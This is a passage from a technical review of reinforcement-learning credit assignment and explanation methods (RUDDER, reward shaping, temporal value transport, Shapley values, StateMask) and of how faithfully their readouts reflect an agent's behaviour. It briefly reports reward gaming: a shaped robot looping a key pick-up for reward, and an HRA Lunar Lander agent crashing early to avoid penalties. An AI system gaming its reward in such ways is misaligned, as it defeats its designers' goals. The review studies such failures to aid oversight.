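In a simpler version of the robot's corridor, there is no litter or discounting, and opening the door earns a reward of 1. The robot passes the key at step 3 and, early in training, picks it up in a quarter of its runs. In one run out of five, a fallen shelf keeps it from reaching the door at step 5. Its chance of success is therefore 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 at the start of a run, 0.8 once it has the key, and 1 once it reaches the door with the key.

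| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction (key, clear path) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | |
| Credit (key, clear path) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Credit (key, blocked path) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Credit (no key) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the successful run, picking up the key gets the most credit. The 0.2 at step 1 is the prediction the episode started with, and RUDDER gives all of it to the first step regardless of what the robot did there.

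The credits add up to the final prediction because the intermediate predictions cancel. If the LSTM's final prediction is 0.9 and the true reward is 1, the credits fall 0.1 short. RUDDER can add the missing 0.1 as an extra reward after the last step or spread it evenly over the episode. Spreading it gives each of the five steps another 0.02, including the steps where the robot only walked.

At step 5 the robot is still holding the key, so a network could predict the reward from that last state alone, without using the pick-up. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem explaining away. To prevent it, they feed the LSTM the differences between successive states. The key then shows up as a change only at step 3, and the LSTM has to store it in memory to predict the reward later.

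With ideal credits, the expected sum of all future rewards is zero after every step. In the table, the last credit after a pick-up is 0.2 in four runs out of five and −0.8 in the fifth, which averages to zero. The agent can then learn the value of an action by averaging the reward it gets immediately. Ordinary Q-learning, by contrast, had to pass the door reward back one step per success. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, when all the reward comes at the end, this condition holds exactly when each step's expected credit is the difference between two successive Q-values of the original task:

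expected credit at step t = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_(t−1), a_(t−1))

### Many credit stories for one optimal policy

Two versions of a task are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return from the start in both. Redistributing rewards without changing any episode's total reward produces a return-equivalent task. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, so both versions have the same optimal policies. This holds even if the LSTM's predictions are badly wrong, provided that the correction restores each episode's total.

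The result is therefore very little evidence that the credits are right. A redistribution could give the door's whole reward to step 2, where the robot was walking past a bare wall, and nothing to taking the key. If failed runs still total zero, taking the key remains the best policy, but someone reading the credits would wrongly conclude that walking past the wall opened the door.

Credits can be extracted from the same trained LSTM in more than one way. Besides differences in prediction, Arjona-Medina and colleagues list integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which are general methods for dividing a network's output among its inputs. They prefer differences because the other two methods use information from later in the episode, which can make the credits noisy. Requiring the expected future reward to be zero removes much of the freedom in assigning credits, since it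 fixes the expected credit at the difference in Q-values. But they impose this requirement to speed up learning, and it depends on the policy, so the credits change as the agent improves.

Pignatelli and colleagues consider a task in which the first action alone decides the outcome. An optimal policy must get that action right but can do anything afterwards, so every later action is also optimal, even though none of them contributes. We therefore can't work out which actions earned the reward just from knowing that the agent behaves optimally.

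The equivalence also requires rewards to count equally whenever they arrive. With a discount factor of 0.9, the original reward at step 5 is worth 0.66 at the start, while the redistributed credits are worth 0.82 because most of them come earlier. Even when the optimal policy is the same under both reward schemes, the agent may not find it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove their algorithm converges to an optimal policy.

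Designers had already used a related technique, reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. If a designer pays the robot 0.5 each time it picks up the key, the robot may learn to pick it up and drop it forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known faults in shaping to rewards that lack a particular form. In the safe form, the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is:

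F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose holding the key has a potential of 0.5, every other state has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. The robot gains 0.5 when it picks up the key and loses 0.5 when it drops it, so repeating the cycle adds no net reward. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy for any choice of Φ, so infinitely many sets of rewards again lead to the same optimal behaviour.

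Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all by a positive factor, may make a suboptimal policy look best. RUDDER's much greater freedom is consistent with this result because the converse concerns rewards that depend on a single move between two states, whereas a redistributed reward can depend on the whole episode. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

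Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that potential-based shaping is a special case of reward redistribution. They argue that shaping can still be exponentially slow because it leaves the original late reward in place, but whether that reward remains depends on the potential. In the key example, one could use the LSTM's prediction as a potential that drops to zero when the episode ends. The extra rewards would then be 0.2, 0, 0.6, 0 and 0.2, followed by −1, which would cancel the door's original reward and give the same result as RUDDER.

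A shaping reward may also contain no evidence. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent that gets no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. The 0.5 for picking up the key could therefore be just the designer's initial guess about what a key is worth.

### When the agent always takes the key

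As the robot improves, it takes the key more often, and the credit changes a great deal even though the effect of taking the key stays the same. Throughout, the robot succeeds in 80% of runs with the key and in none without it.

| How often the robot takes the key | Prediction before step 3 | Credit for taking it | Credit for leaving it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
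| 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.08 | −0.72 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

A robot that always takes the key gets no credit for taking it. The LSTM already predicts a 0.8 chance of success at step 1, so the first step receives the whole 0.8 and the pick-up doesn't change the prediction. A better LSTM wouldn't help, because the ideal credit for the pick-up is the difference between two Q-values, and both are 0.8. The condition that makes the credits ideal for learning causes this problem, because it requires expected future rewards to be zero, so a predictable step can't receive any credit.

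Differences in prediction therefore measure how much a step changes the expected result. A cause changes the prediction only if it was uncertain beforehand. Similarly, an action the policy always takes has zero advantage, because its value equals the policy's average.

News also includes luck. In the successful run, step 5 gets 0.2 because the path turned out to be clear, which the robot did not cause. Suppose the robot can see through a window at step 2 whether the shelf has fallen. If the path is clear, the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.25 at the window and to 1 when the robot takes the key. The credit for the key is now 0.75 instead of 0.6 because the robot learned earlier that the path was clear, even though the corridor, the robot's actions and the result are the same.

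This isn't a problem for training, because an agent that always takes the key has nothing left to learn about it. The information also isn't lost, since the last column of the table shows that the credits for taking and leaving the key always differ by 0.8, the full causal effect. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove more generally that, with ideal credits, each action's new Q-value is its old one minus an amount that depends only on the state, so the differences between actions in the same state don't change. But a robot that always takes the key produces no runs in which it leaves the key, so the −0.8 in the last row has to come from old runs or from the LSTM's prediction for a situation missing from its recent data.

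This is a further reason to trace a habit through the agent's training, since the credits of a finished agent mostly show surprises.

Even a record of the redistributed rewards from training may omit part of the signal the agent learned from. For Atari games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues combined RUDDER with PPO and calculated two advantages for each action, one from the original rewards and one from the redistributed rewards. The agent learned from a weighted average of the two, and the second had more weight when the LSTM predicted final returns well.

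Errors in the predictor also create false credit, because a step is credited whenever the prediction rises, even by accident. On 52 Atari games, PPO with RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 and plain PPO in 23. On *Bowling*, where the reward comes only at the end of a turn, RUDDER raised the final score from 56 to 192. On *Hero*, it cut the score from 32,383 to 15,068. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attributed the *Hero* result to spurious redistributed rewards and a poor result on *Double Dunk* to explaining away. These scores show whether the credits helped the agent learn, which is a weaker test of the credits than comparing them with causes the experimenter has planted.

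### Memory and attention

An agent with a memory can refer directly to an earlier event. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that stores a compressed record of every moment. To recall, the agent produces a search key and compares it with all the stored records. Records that match more closely get larger attention weights, and the weights for each search add up to one. The agent uses what it recalls to predict future reward and choose its actions.

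Their algorithm, temporal value transport (TVT), uses these weights to assign credit. When the agent strongly recalls an earlier moment, TVT adds the value the agent now predicts, which is an estimate of future reward, to the reward at that earlier moment. The agent then learns from the altered rewards, so the actions around the recalled moment become more likely.

Hung and colleagues designed TVT for tasks in which a useful early action is followed by a long, unrelated activity. In one task, the agent can search a small maze for a coloured square. It then collects apples for 30 seconds and finally has to choose the matching square from a line-up. The apples give reward whether or not the agent searched, and they make the total reward vary widely between episodes, which hides the effect of finding the square. Hung and colleagues calculate that the signal-to-noise ratio of the update for the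 early actions is inversely proportional to the variance of the apple rewards when that variance is large. In their main setting, the variance is 630, a standard deviation of about 25 points. TVT avoids much of this noise by linking the final choice directly to the search, skipping the apple phase.

A chart of the attention weights shows which past moments the agent recalled, but not whether its actions at those moments helped earn the reward. In a simpler version of the task, the agent starts the episode facing the coloured square and doesn't have to search for it. At step 526, as the agent enters the final room, the weights from one search of its memory concentrate on the first few steps, when it was looking at the square. The agent had done nothing then to earn the later reward. The weights show where it got information it needs now, and they would probably look much the same if it had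 found the square by exploring cleverly, so an overseer has to know the task to tell these cases apart.

The weights also have to add up to one, so the chart shows weight on some memories even when none is relevant. TVT adds rewards without removing an equal amount elsewhere. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same, and Hung and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm includes heuristic elements.

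Pignatelli and colleagues group TVT with two later methods that also associate rewards with remembered events. Synthetic returns, by Raposo and colleagues, trains a network to express each reward as a sum of contributions from earlier states. The agent receives a state's estimated contribution as an extra reward when it reaches that state, so it can receive a reward for the key before it reaches the door. Self-attentional credit assignment, by Ferret and colleagues, trains an attention network to predict rewards from the preceding steps and uses its attention weights to divide each reward among those steps. The divided rewards then guide an agent's training, including in a new environment. Both methods assign credit using a model of what predicts reward, so an event that only accompanies the true cause can receive some of the credit.

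### Hindsight and counterfactual credit

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, starts from the result and asks how much more likely it makes a particular action. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and let P(a|s, z) be the probability that it took a, given that the return turned out to be z. In the form that Pignatelli and colleagues give, the credit is:

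credit = (1 − π(a|s) / P(a|s, z)) × z

The robot takes the key in 25% of all runs and in every run where the door opens, so the credit for taking the key in a successful run is (1 − 0.25/1) × 1 = 0.75. An action that is equally common in successful and failed runs, such as looking at the wall, gets zero credit because its probability given success equals its overall probability. In a blocked run the return is zero, so the credit for taking the key is also zero. The average credit over all runs in which the robot takes the key is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which equals both RUDDER's credit and the advantage.

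The method assesses each action separately, so the credits need not add up to the return. If the robot also had to pick the right one of four corridors, and chose at random, that choice would get 0.75 too, and the two credits would add up to 1.5 for a reward of 1. Someone used to charts whose bars add up to the total could easily misread these credits.

The formula also assigns no blame for leaving the key. A robot without the key always ends with a return of zero, and the formula multiplies by the return, so the result is zero. The formula matches the advantage only if each action has some chance of leading to each return, and leaving the key can never lead to a return of 1.

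To use the formula, the agent needs a network that estimates P(a|s, z), in effect predicting from the result which action the agent took. The agent then uses the credits in place of ordinary advantages when it updates its policy, so prediction errors affect both the explanation and the training.

Counterfactual credit assignment (Mesnard et al., 2021) tries to separate an action's effect from luck. Its critic estimates value using information about what happened later, provided that information is independent of the action being evaluated. In the corridor, whether the path was clear meets this condition. When the path is clear, the robot succeeds in 25% of runs on average, so taking the key gets a credit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and leaving it gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. When the shelf has fallen, both choices get zero because neither could have succeeded.

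Without the independence condition, the critic could use the fact that the door opened. It would then predict a return of 1 regardless of its other inputs, and taking the key would get no credit. The designer usually can't list the lucky events in advance, so a network has to learn a summary of the future that contains as little information as possible about the action. The credit here is the part of the return that luck doesn't account for. As with hindsight credit, the agent learns from it, and the credits for separate actions needn't add up to the return.

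Neither method gives credit for taking the key if the robot always takes it. In the hindsight formula, both probabilities are 1, so the credit is zero. The counterfactual version compares the robot's return with its average return under the same luck, and the two are equal if the robot always takes the key. Despite the method's name, that average includes runs without the key only if the policy sometimes leaves it behind.

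*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) describes a more direct method for small tasks in which the agent sees the whole state. The method counts how often each part of the state changes after each action, and treats a part as under the agent's control if the rates differ between actions by more than chance would explain. For the robot, this would pick out "holding the key" and exclude the fallen shelf. At each decision that affects a controlled part, the method then records the average return of whole episodes separately for each action. It does not divide up the return, but the agent uses the averages to choose its actions, and an overseer could read them as 0.8 for taking the key and 0 for leaving it.

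The comparison still works once the robot settles on taking the key, because the method has tried each action at least 60 times and kept the results. It also relies on a state with a few separate parts that a program can count. For language-model agents, Selvakumar replaces the test with a fixed rule that marks any tool call that changes the environment. This rule assumes where the important decisions are instead of finding them.

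### Shapley values

With so many possible divisions, it would help to have a principle for choosing one. Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, provide one for a group of players who earn something together. A player's share is the average amount by which the total rises when the player joins, taken over every order in which the group could assemble. For n players and a function v that gives the earnings of any subgroup C, the share of player i is:

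φ_i = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over all subgroups that don't include i. The shares always add up to the difference between what the full group earns and what an empty group earns. They are also the only division that satisfies a set of four fairness conditions.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023), the players are features of the agent's current state, such as the robot's position or whether it holds the key. The explanations therefore divide credit among what the agent can observe at one moment, not among past events. They are post-hoc, and the agent doesn't learn from them.

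The attribution is unique only after someone chooses what v measures, and Beechey and colleagues show how much this choice matters. In one of their grid worlds, the agent should go north from each of four squares. Going north is worth 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. If v is the agent's value estimate, an agent that knows neither of its coordinates expects 8.5. For an agent in a lower square, learning the vertical coordinate lowers the estimate to 8, and learning the horizontal coordinate doesn't change it, whichever comes first. The vertical coordinate therefore gets −0.5 and the horizontal coordinate gets 0. But the agent goes north and earns 8 whether or not it sees the coordinates, so the −0.5 explains the agent's prediction but not its performance.

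In their tic-tac-toe example, the error is in the opposite direction. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and every position has a value of zero. In one position, the agent has to block the opponent's two marks in a row. It needs to see those two squares to know where to play, but all nine squares get zero credit because hiding them leaves the predicted result at a draw. This is the same problem as with the always-taken key. The value function predicts the result as if the agent will keep playing perfectly, even with the crucial squares hidden.

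If v is instead the probability that the policy takes a given action, the shares explain the decision, but they can also mislead. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent that turns left at a junction when it sees a road sign and right otherwise. The sign gets a large share of the credit for turning left, but it doesn't improve the agent's performance because both routes are equally short.

Beechey and colleagues instead propose using performance, measured by how the agent's expected return changes when it has to act without a feature. This includes the effects of hiding the feature on behaviour. In the grid world, it correctly gives both coordinates zero. The full calculation takes a lot of computation, since even nine squares have 512 subsets and each needs its own estimate. To hide a feature, Beechey and colleagues average over the states that the agent visits and that agree with the features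 it can still see. Earlier studies often used a standard software package that treats features as independent, which can produce combinations that never occur, such as a robot that is past a locked door but has never held the key. A later paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), develops separate explanations for an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions.

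The players can also be past actions. Selvakumar mentions a recent method that uses Shapley values and a causal model to spread credit over every step of an episode. In the corridor, suppose the path is clear and the two players are taking the key and pushing the door. If removing a player means the robot does nothing at that step, neither action alone produces any reward and both together produce 1, so each gets 0.5, even if the robot takes the key in every run. If removing a player means the robot does whatever its policy usually does, a robot that always takes the key and pushes the door still succeeds, so both actions get zero.

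## Computational checks: does the readout match the agent?

The convergence theorem for drQ doesn't cover neural networks, so researchers have to test whether a network's readout is right. They either compare the readout with a known answer, or alter the agent and check whether its behaviour changes where the explanation implies it should.

### Component values in Cliffworld

Juozapaitis and colleagues built Cliffworld, a grid small enough to solve exactly. The agent loses 10 points for stepping onto a cliff, and it earns 10 for gold bars, 1 for an empty treasure chest and 15 for a full one. It also has to avoid a monster. Reaching a cliff, the monster or a chest ends the episode, but collecting gold doesn't. The best route to the full chest goes around and along a row of cliffs.

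They trained agents with HRA, with drDQN (the neural-network version of drQ) and with a similar version of decomposed SARSA. Repeatedly during training, they used the grid's known rules to calculate how much of each kind of reward the agent's current policy would earn. They measured the average gap between these exact values and the learned ones. An agent that played badly could still pass this test if its learned components matched the rewards its own policy would earn.

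The gap fell almost to zero for drDQN and decomposed SARSA, and both learned the best route. HRA's gap stayed large, and it failed the task. In a cell directly below the treasure, it should have moved up, but it kept moving right into a wall until the episode ran out. Its estimates for treasure were similar to drDQN's, but it also predicted gold for every action that kept the episode going. This trained agent has the same fault as the one in the two-exit example.

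The result for decomposed SARSA is better than the theory suggests. SARSA learns values for an agent that still explores, and these agents explored on 10% of steps even late in training. Beside a cliff, one random move in four leads over the edge, so exploration should lower the cliff estimate by about 0.25 for each step there. Errors of that size in a few cells could have little effect on an average over the whole grid.

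The test also gives little evidence about larger networks. The input had one entry for each cell, and a single linear layer turned it into values, so the network in effect stored a table. Cliffworld therefore tests the learning rule more than a network's estimates for states it has never seen. In a bigger task, one could approximate the true values by running the policy many times from the same state and averaging each kind of reward, but this would take a lot of simulation.

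### Retraining an agent to get a readout

Temporal reward decomposition needs a network with more outputs than an ordinary DQN, so Towers and colleagues trained new agents to replace existing ones. Each new agent (the student) first learned from a million stored steps of play by the original agent (the teacher), then played four million steps itself. Throughout, the training penalised the student when its action probabilities differed from the teacher's.

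The students played at least as well as their teachers in the three Atari games tested. These scores come from one training run per game:

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Towers and colleagues also varied the length of the list and the number of steps per entry, with three repeats of each setting, and found no significant loss of performance. Training ran about 10% slower, partly because the teacher had to run alongside the student. Each run took about seven hours on one GPU.

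A student can match or beat its teacher's score and still be a different agent. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, warn that retraining an agent to make it explainable may compromise its integrity as well as its performance. A student that scores 13% more than its teacher at *Ms. Pac-Man* presumably behaves differently, and the readout describes the student's behavior.

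Towers and colleagues compared the two agents' Q-values, and the gap became small during training. But small errors can change a decision. The drone in their example prefers the coins to the treasure chest by only 0.26. If a student overestimated the chest by 0.15 and underestimated the coins by 0.15, it would choose the chest, even though the mean squared error would be just 0.0225. The share of states in which both agents choose the same action would be more useful to an overseer.

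The simplest way to avoid this problem is to deploy the student instead of the original agent. The readout then belongs to the agent that is acting, and the developer only has to decide whether the student's behaviour is acceptable. If the original stays in use, perhaps because a company has already tested and approved it, the student's readout is a post-hoc explanation and needs a separate test of its fidelity to the original.

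Matching the total also doesn't show that the individual entries are right, since many lists add up to the same Q-value. The evidence for the entries is mostly that they look plausible. In *Space Invaders*, the student predicted a reward every 8 or 9 steps, which fits how often the agent can shoot an alien. In *Breakout*, it predicted one about every 15 steps. A stricter test would let the agent play on and compare each forecast with what happened. If rewards are either 0 or 1, a reward should arrive on the fifteenth step about 70% of the time when the forecast for that step is 0.7.

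### Planted causes

Researchers can test a backward explanation, which is about the past, by building a task in which they know which action mattered. Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed three such tasks for RUDDER.

In one of them, Trace-Back, the agent makes 20 moves on a grid. If it starts by moving up and then right, it loses 50 points immediately but gains 150 at the end. Any other start earns 50 points immediately and nothing later. The agent's moves after the first two are random, so only the first two determine its reward. In another task, the agent can walk to a bomb and defuse it for a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end, but it earns small immediate rewards for running away. In the third, the agent chooses between two branches of a tree, and chance determines the rest of its path.

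Arjona-Medina and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best possible expected return. Over 100 trials, RUDDER needed significantly fewer episodes than every alternative they tried, and the difference grew as the reward delay increased.

This is good evidence that the redistributed rewards helped the agent learn, but they could have helped even if they were assigned to the wrong moves. Suppose a method gave all 150 points in Trace-Back to the second move. Q-learning would need only one more update to pass that value back to the first move, so learning would still be fast. But someone reading the credits would conclude that the first move didn't matter.

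One could easily score the credits directly. In Trace-Back, the return is settled after the second move, so every later credit should be zero, and one could report how much credit falls on those moves. For the Atari game *Bowling*, Arjona-Medina and colleagues show an episode in which the credit falls on the actions that steer the ball. This is encouraging, but it is only one example.

Selvakumar used a watch-repair task to compare RUDDER with bookmarking, the method that tests which parts of the state an agent controls. At step 0 the agent sees one of four brands of watch and decides whether to repair it. A repaired watch sells 50 steps later, with delivery costs deducted, and nothing the agent does in between has any effect. Based on the stated prices and costs, repairing earns an average of 3.5 for two of the brands and loses an average of 1.5 for the other two. Randomness in delivery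 gives the result a standard deviation of about 11, so a single episode is weak evidence of whether repairing a brand is profitable.

In all 20 runs, bookmarking correctly identified the planted structure, in which the agent controlled whether the watch was repaired but not the brand, the clock or the two counters of delivery problems. This does test attribution, but it is an easy test, with two actions and only five parts of the state to classify.

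Bookmarking learned faster than RUDDER, reaching 95% correct decisions after 1,532 episodes on average, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER, a statistically significant difference. Much of Bookmarking's figure comes from the settings. It tries both actions 60 times for each brand, which takes 480 episodes, and the score averages the last 750 decisions. These add up to 1,230, and 19 of the 20 runs finished between 1,196 and 1,221. That consistency is a little surprising, given how much luck affects the returns. A rough calculation suggests that about one run in four should have misjudged at least one unprofitable brand after 60 repairs.

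Selvakumar didn't score RUDDER's credits, so the slower learning doesn't show that they were wrong. Correct credits might also look wrong in this task. At each step, a repaired watch has a 5% chance of a delivery problem that reduces the return by 7 points. A perfect prediction of the return already allows for this risk, so it falls by 6.65 when a problem occurs and rises by 0.35 when none does. In many episodes, the largest credit would therefore go to a delivery problem long after the repair. These credits would correctly follow changes in the expected return, but they would fail a test of whether the method picks out the decisive action. Anyone planting a cause to test a method has to decide first which of these the credits are meant to show.

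### Changing the steps marked as important

In most tasks nobody knows in advance which steps deserve credit, but researchers can still test the readout by intervening on the agent. If a step was critical, a different action there should change the final reward.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, turned this idea into an explanation method. They keep the agent's policy fixed and train a second network, the mask, that either keeps the agent's action at each step or replaces it with a different one chosen at random. The mask is trained to replace many actions while keeping the total reward close to the original. The steps where it keeps the agent's action are the critical ones. In Pong, for example, the agent's moves hardly matter while the ball is moving towards the opponent, but a random move as the ball reaches the agent's paddle will probably lose the point.

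In the robot's corridor, the mask would have to leave step 0 unmasked, because leaving the key behind cuts the return from 9.00 to 2.44. The robot has no alternative actions at the later steps. An older approach marks the steps with the highest values. The robot's Q-values are 9, 10, 10, 10 and 10, so this approach would rank the four later steps above the pick-up at step 0, even though all five values are correct.

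*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses only recorded episodes and their final rewards. It fits a separate model to predict the final reward and takes the importance of each step from the weights in that model's last layer. It does not use attention weights on the input because these may not reflect what the rest of the network does with that input. In the basic version, each position has the same weight in every episode, so the fortieth step is equally important whether or not the agent was in danger. EDGE adjusts for this by adding steps strongly correlated with the important ones. Cheng and colleagues object that EDGE works poorly on long episodes.

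Guo and colleagues report higher fidelity than earlier methods in three games, and Cheng and colleagues report the same for StateMask across ten tasks. But StateMask is trained to find steps where random actions do no harm, so tests that randomise actions favour it.

Such tests can also miss a cause when a later action can make up for an earlier one. Suppose the robot's room contains two keys, and the robot picks up the second if it failed to take the first. Randomising either pick-up alone doesn't change the outcome, so testing one step at a time would identify neither as important. StateMask covers the whole episode, so it would have to leave one pick-up unrandomised, but the choice between them would be arbitrary.

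The size of the drop in reward is also ambiguous. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends the masking idea to groups of agents that share information. It randomises actions at the steps each method marks as critical, and treats a larger drop as a sign that the method chose better steps. Yet it also presents smaller drops as evidence that its agents are robust. A small drop could mean either that the agents recover well or that the method marked the wrong steps. The paper's figures also need checking, because it reports a score of 22.5 in Pong, where a game ends at 21 points.

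### Hiding the features marked as important

Researchers can run the same kind of test on the inputs to a single decision. Lu and colleagues, whose agents learn a separate set of factors for each reward component, hide everything outside those factors and count how often the agent still chooses the same action:

fidelity = (decisions that stay the same) / (all decisions)

A mask that hides nothing would score 100%, so they also measure how much of the state each mask leaves visible. Even when a mask leaves little visible, a high score shows only that the agent still chooses the same action. The expected treasure and the expected fuel cost could each change by the same amount for every action, which would leave the agent's choice unchanged but make the overseer's chart wrong.

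In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues compared seven methods that rank state features by their importance to the agent's action. In a masking test, they set features to zero and checked how often the agent still chose the same action. Hiding important features should change more decisions than hiding unimportant ones. In a noise test, they altered features slightly and measured how much the agent's output changed. They averaged the results over different numbers of altered features.

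The two tests can disagree about the same explanation. TabularSHAP, Xiong and colleagues' own method, trains decision trees to imitate the agent and calculates Shapley values for the trees, while integrated gradients works directly on the agent's network. The agent balances a pole on a moving cart in Cart Pole and steers a bird through gaps in Flappy Bird.

| Game and method | Same action, important features hidden (lower is better) | Same action, unimportant features hidden (higher is better) | Output change, noise on important features (higher is better) | Output change, noise on unimportant features (lower is better) |
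|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Cart Pole, integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| Flappy Bird, TabularSHAP | 0.331 | 0.566 | 3.019 | 1.685 |
| Flappy Bird, integrated gradients | 0.609 | 0.511 | 3.104 | 1.738 |

In Cart Pole, TabularSHAP had the best masking scores of all seven methods. In the noise test, however, the features it ranked as unimportant affected the output more than the important ones did. A random ranking should do better than that, because on average it would show no difference. In Flappy Bird, integrated gradients passed the noise test but failed the masking test, as did every other method except TabularSHAP. For those six methods, hiding the "important" features changed fewer decisions than hiding the rest. (The paper's text describes this comparison the wrong way round.)

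Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's weaker noise scores to the uncertainty that perturbation introduces. A simpler possibility is that the two tests measure different things. Suppose a car brakes whenever its speed is above 50. At 80, a little noise doesn't change the action, but setting the speed to zero does. So whether speed counts as important depends on how large a change the overseer has in mind.

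Setting a feature to zero also doesn't remove it. In Cart Pole, an angle of zero means that the pole is perfectly upright, so the agent receives a falsely favorable reading instead of no information. Zuo and colleagues raise a related concern, that perturbation-based methods alter each input independently of the others. The choice of ranking also matters because some methods give features negative scores. Xiong and colleagues ranked features both with and without the sign and reported whichever result was better, which may overstate how well those methods perform.

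They also tested how much an explanation changes when the state changes slightly. Stable explanations are convenient for readers, but a method that gave the same explanation for every state would be perfectly stable. When two actions are nearly tied, a faithful explanation may have to change abruptly, because a slight change in the state can change the agent's choice.

### When a separate policy chooses

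In Cliffworld, the network that produced the component values also chose the actions, so even HRA's readout showed the values used to choose actions, although it was wrong about future rewards. By contrast, a PPO agent's critic may forecast rewards accurately while its policy, a separate network or output, chooses actions on a different basis.

Suppose an agent in the two-exit task is partway through training. An accurate critic would value going left at 10 and going right at 15. Training changes the policy gradually, so the agent still goes left 60% of the time. The RDX correctly shows that going right is better by 5 points, but it doesn't explain why the agent has just gone left.

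An overseer often can't draw that chart, because a PPO critic usually estimates only the value of the current state, not of each action. Towers and colleagues show that their method can also split a state value by time, but the result averages over whatever the policy might do next. If the drone flies down to the coins 80% of the time and up to the chest otherwise, the state value splits into 0, 0.76, 0.72, 0.69 and 1.30. The last entry combines the fourth coin with the chest, and the overseer can't tell from the list that the drone has two routes.

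One could measure the gap between a policy and its critic by counting how often the policy's most likely action is also the one with the highest estimated value, and by calculating the difference in estimated value when it isn't. The published evidence is less direct. Cheng and colleagues say that explanations based on value functions have low fidelity because a state's value doesn't always reflect its importance to the final reward. That is a separate problem, since it affects even the robot, which acts directly on exact Q-values. We therefore can't use a poor result for a value-based ranking to judge how far a policy has departed from its critic.

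Some methods query the policy instead of the critic. StateMask needs only the agent's observations and actions. Xiong and colleagues' masking test also works on an agent with a separate policy, and they applied it to one that plays a commercial basketball game whose state has 520 numbers. These methods can show which steps affected the result or which inputs affected the action, but not which rewards the agent was pursuing.

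*TalkToAgent* runs the policy in a simulator, which can supply the missing forecast. For the agent that still goes left, simulating each action would correctly show 10 points of gold on the left and 15 of treasure on the right. To find out why the policy favours the left, a developer would have to look at the advantages that strengthened that action during training.

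## Case reports: what developers found by reading decomposed values

An accurate readout is useful only if a developer can learn something from it. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried to learn from readouts of agents they had trained to play Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. At each step, the agent can fire the main, left or right engine, or do nothing. It gains 100 points for a safe landing, loses 100 for a crash, and loses points for burning fuel. The rest of the reward is shaping, which the team split into four components for the lander's angle, leg contact with the ground, distance from the pad and speed.

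The agents trained with drDQN and decomposed SARSA learned to land safely, while the HRA agent got steadily worse. The team then stepped through recorded games and compared the component values of different actions.

### Shaping rewards drove the decisions

In one state near the pad, the drDQN agent preferred firing the main engine to doing nothing. The team thought avoiding a crash should matter most there, but the speed and distance shaping rewards dominated the MSX. They reported that other decisions generally looked similar and concluded that shaping almost entirely governed both successful agents. They don't say how many decisions they examined, and they report no test of whether reducing the shaping changed the agents' behavior.

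*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues at Sony AI, 2022) later reported much the same pattern in another type of agent, trained on a version of the game with continuous engine controls. Averaged over ten training runs, the shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence on the agent's actions. The pattern is therefore probably not limited to one agent or one state.

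It's less clear what the pattern means. An RDX changes only one action, and a skilled agent that misses one engine burn can correct for it a moment later, so the crash bar may be short even if the agent has learned to make avoiding crashes its top priority. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the influence of the crash penalty started high and then fell. This is what we'd expect if the agent first learned to avoid crashes, after which a single action rarely risked causing one.

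However, the tall shaping bars mean that either the lander's shaping lacks the safe form that Ng and colleagues described or the learned values are inaccurate. In the safe form, the discounted extra rewards add up to minus the potential of the starting state, as long as the potential is zero at the end. That total is the same for every action, so every shaping bar in an RDX would be zero. If the lander's shaping lacks this form, it may have changed which policy is best.

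### An agent that preferred to crash

The HRA agent crashed by flying out of the frame or toppling over. Shortly before one crash, it preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine, and the RDX showed an advantage for doing nothing in fuel, speed and stability. Juozapaitis and colleagues inferred that the agent was ending the game early to avoid further penalties, and attributed this to HRA optimising each component independently.

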